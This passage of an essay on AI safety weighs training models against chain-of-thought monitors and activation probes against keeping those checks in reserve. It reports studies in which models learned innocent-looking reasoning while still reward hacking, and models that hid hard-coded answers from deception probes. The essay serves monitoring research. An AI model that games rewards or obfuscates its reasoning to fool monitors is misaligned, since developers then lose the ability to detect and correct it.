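A check can stay out of the reward and still affect which model a developer releases. Matt MacDermott, whose argument the same essay summarizes, thinks using a check this way is very different from training against it. He imagines a developer with a list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model. In his example, 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test. The developer discards any model that fails and starts again with another method.

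Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead penalized each model for failing, and misaligned models could easily learn to pass, a model that passes would have about a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as before the check.

MacDermott's calculation assumes that the developer knows how often its methods work and that each attempt is independent of the others. Real attempts resemble one another, and perhaps none of them works. Suppose it is equally likely that half of the developer's models are aligned and that none are. With the same test, a model passes 50% of the time if half are aligned and 10% of the time if none are. The developer keeps the first model that passes.

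| Which candidate passes | Chance that it is aligned |
|---|---|
| The first | 75% |
| The fifth, after four failures | 29% |
| The tenth, after nine failures | 2% |

For the fifth candidate, the probability of four failures followed by a pass is 0.5⁵, or 0.031, in the good case and 0.9⁴ × 0.1, or 0.066, in the bad one. The good case therefore has a probability of 32%, and 90% of the models that pass in it are aligned, so the chance that the released model is aligned is 29%. The test and the passing result are the same in every row, so someone who hears only that the released model passed cannot tell whether its chance of being aligned is 75% or 2%. If none of the methods works, a developer who tries ten models still has a 65% chance of seeing at least one pass.

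Debugging has a similar effect. Suppose a set of training environments contains 100 exploits, and a monitor reliably recognizes 90 of them. The developer fixes those 90. The fixes are worthwhile, but the monitor catches none of the 10 exploits that remain, so a lack of alerts is not evidence that the environments are free of exploits. The monitor's recall has fallen from 90% to zero, even though neither the monitor nor the model has changed.

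Deciding when to stop training is a subtler case. In the experiment with Qwen3-8B, detectors usually degraded over a period of training instead of all at once, so a few checks along the way could give a warning that a single test at the end would miss. But a developer who keeps whichever version scores best is selecting for a good score on the check. The standard solution in machine learning is to use one set of data for choices made during training and another for a single final test. A developer could divide its monitors the same way.

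According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, when a model fails the final test, the chance that the next attempt is aligned depends on how far back the developer restarts training and how much the developer has learned from the failure. Repeating only the last stage of training until the model passes is close to training on the test.

Reserving a check is not always the better use of it, either. By Bayes' rule,

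odds of alignment after a pass = odds before × *P*(pass | aligned) / *P*(pass | misaligned)

In MacDermott's example, the odds that a model that passes is aligned are 1/9 × 0.9/0.1 = 1, or even. Suppose that training on the test raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, but also taught every misaligned model to pass. A pass would then be uninformative, yet the odds would be 1.5, better than before. But the developer would need another check to find out whether the share was 60% or still 10%.

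### Reading activations when the reasoning fails

A model's activations may still reveal cheating after training has made its reasoning look innocent. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested this by rewarding open models both for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. As in Baker and colleagues' experiment, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to cheat.

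The study used two environments, a set of basic programming problems that the model could solve honestly and one called Largest Island, where it could earn the reward only by cheating. Linear probes on activations from the model's reasoning still had high recall after the monitor had been fooled. The study also found that cheating made the model's internal representations during the reasoning diverge from those during the answer, which might give developers another warning sign.

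High recall isn't enough for a monitor, because a probe that flagged every attempt would have perfect recall. In Largest Island, only cheating earns the reward, so a probe that detected successful attempts of any kind would appear to detect cheating. The programming problems are therefore the better test. The model was trained against the reasoning monitor, not the probes, so the result supports keeping probes out of training as a separate check but doesn't show that they would still work if they were part of the reward.

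These probes held up better than the ones in the Qwen3-8B experiment, possibly because the Qwen3-8B probes read a frozen copy of the original model, which can respond only to evidence in the text. A cheating model's own activations may contain information that its text no longer does. If so, reading a frozen copy may be the wrong choice for a probe reserved as a check, even though it protects a probe used as a reward.

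Other work confirms that activations can contain information before it appears in the text. Goodfire trained probes to predict a model's final answer to multiple-choice questions from its activations while it was still reasoning. On easy recall questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the start, well before a monitor reading the text could identify it. Averaged over the course of the reasoning, the best probes, which combine activations from many words, were right 88% of the time. Linear probes, which use one word at a time, were right at most 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A developer who had kept only linear probes as a check would have wrongly concluded that the activations contained almost no information about the answer.

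*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, by Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, introduces nine tasks that require more than an ordinary reading of a model's reasoning, such as predicting what the model will do next. Probes often did better on these tasks than language models prompted to act as monitors. But the researchers had looked for tasks on which a GPT-5.2 monitor did badly on unfamiliar cases, and they still count reading the chain of thought among the best safety techniques. A reserved check is meant to catch what a reader of the reasoning misses, and these results show that probes can do some of that.

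### Spending probes or spending reasoning

Defenders of training on probes stress that developers can fit new probes afterwards. If training on a probe changes how a model represents deception, a new probe may find the new representation. But once training on a reasoning monitor has removed a plan from the text, even a better monitor of the text cannot recover it.

But a new probe needs labelled examples. Researchers have them because they planted the exploit and know which attempts used it. A developer whose model has just stopped triggering a deception detector may have no confirmed cases of deception from that model. The developer would then have to fit the new probe to older or invented cases, which may not resemble what the model now does.

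A person who reads a model's written reasoning can notice misbehaviour that nobody thought to look for, while a probe detects only the concept it was fitted to detect. Losing the reasoning as a check would therefore be worse, which is a reason to train on probes rather than on the reasoning. But damage to the reasoning is also easier to notice. Any reader can see that a model has started to praise its own code hundreds of times, whereas nobody would notice a comparable change in its activations without a tool built to find it.

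Training against probes also changes the text that models write. Models trained against deception probes have learned to present hard-coded answers as good engineering, or to hide them in irrelevant text. So far, readers can spot these tricks fairly easily.

The damage a reward does may depend more on whether it conflicts with the task than on whether it uses probes or reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues, who classified rewards on the reasoning by whether they agree with, conflict with or are unrelated to the reward on the output. Training with conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor. For example, a penalty for mentioning a hack conflicts with a task that rewards the hack. The essay suggests that a reward for readable writing would rarely conflict with anything.

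For now, a developer who must train on either a probe or the model's written reasoning is better off training on a probe for a narrow property that outsiders can verify, such as factual error, and keeping the reasoning untrained as a check. This will change once models can plan serious harm without writing it down. Activations will then be the main place left to look, and developers will need probes they have not already trained against.

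### What to record before and after training

To tell improvement from obfuscation, a developer needs a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on any explanation, such as how often a model uses planted exploits or fails hidden tests. The developer can then compare that measure with the number of cases each detector flags.

| Direct measure of misbehaviour | Flags from the detector used in training | Flags from the reserved detector | Likely meaning |
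|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Fall | The model improved |
| Unchanged | Fall | Unchanged | Obfuscation, but the reserved detector still works |
| Unchanged | Fall | Fall | Obfuscation that also evades the reserved detector |

Without the direct measure, the top and bottom rows look the same. The direct measure can also miss a change, because planted exploits cover only the misbehaviour that someone thought to plant.

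Flag counts alone are too crude for the comparison, so the developer should record each detector's scores for known cheats and for honest work separately. A detector can fail either by missing cheats or by flagging everything. If the scores have shifted but still separate the two groups, a new threshold will fix the detector. In the Qwen3-8B experiment, reserved detectors seemed to need a new threshold more often than they lost the ability to separate the groups. The developer should also record which cases all the detectors miss before and after training, because a growing overlap would show that the detectors are becoming less independent.

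These measurements require enough known cases. With 100 planted cheats before training and 100 after, a fall in a detector's recall from 90% to 80% would be barely distinguishable from chance.

The developer also needs a second training run that is the same except for the penalty. Most detectors in the Qwen3-8B experiment lost a little accuracy even when no detector was in the reward, so a before-and-after comparison would have overstated the penalty's effect. OpenAI got such a comparison run for its accidental grading by repeating the training for GPT-5.4 Instant.

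The developer should keep the starting model, several versions saved during training, and a log of every time anyone used a reserved check. The saved models let researchers fit new probes later and find out when a detector began to fail. The log should include the candidates the developer rejected and the environments it repaired, because a pass on the tenth attempt is much weaker evidence than a pass on the first.
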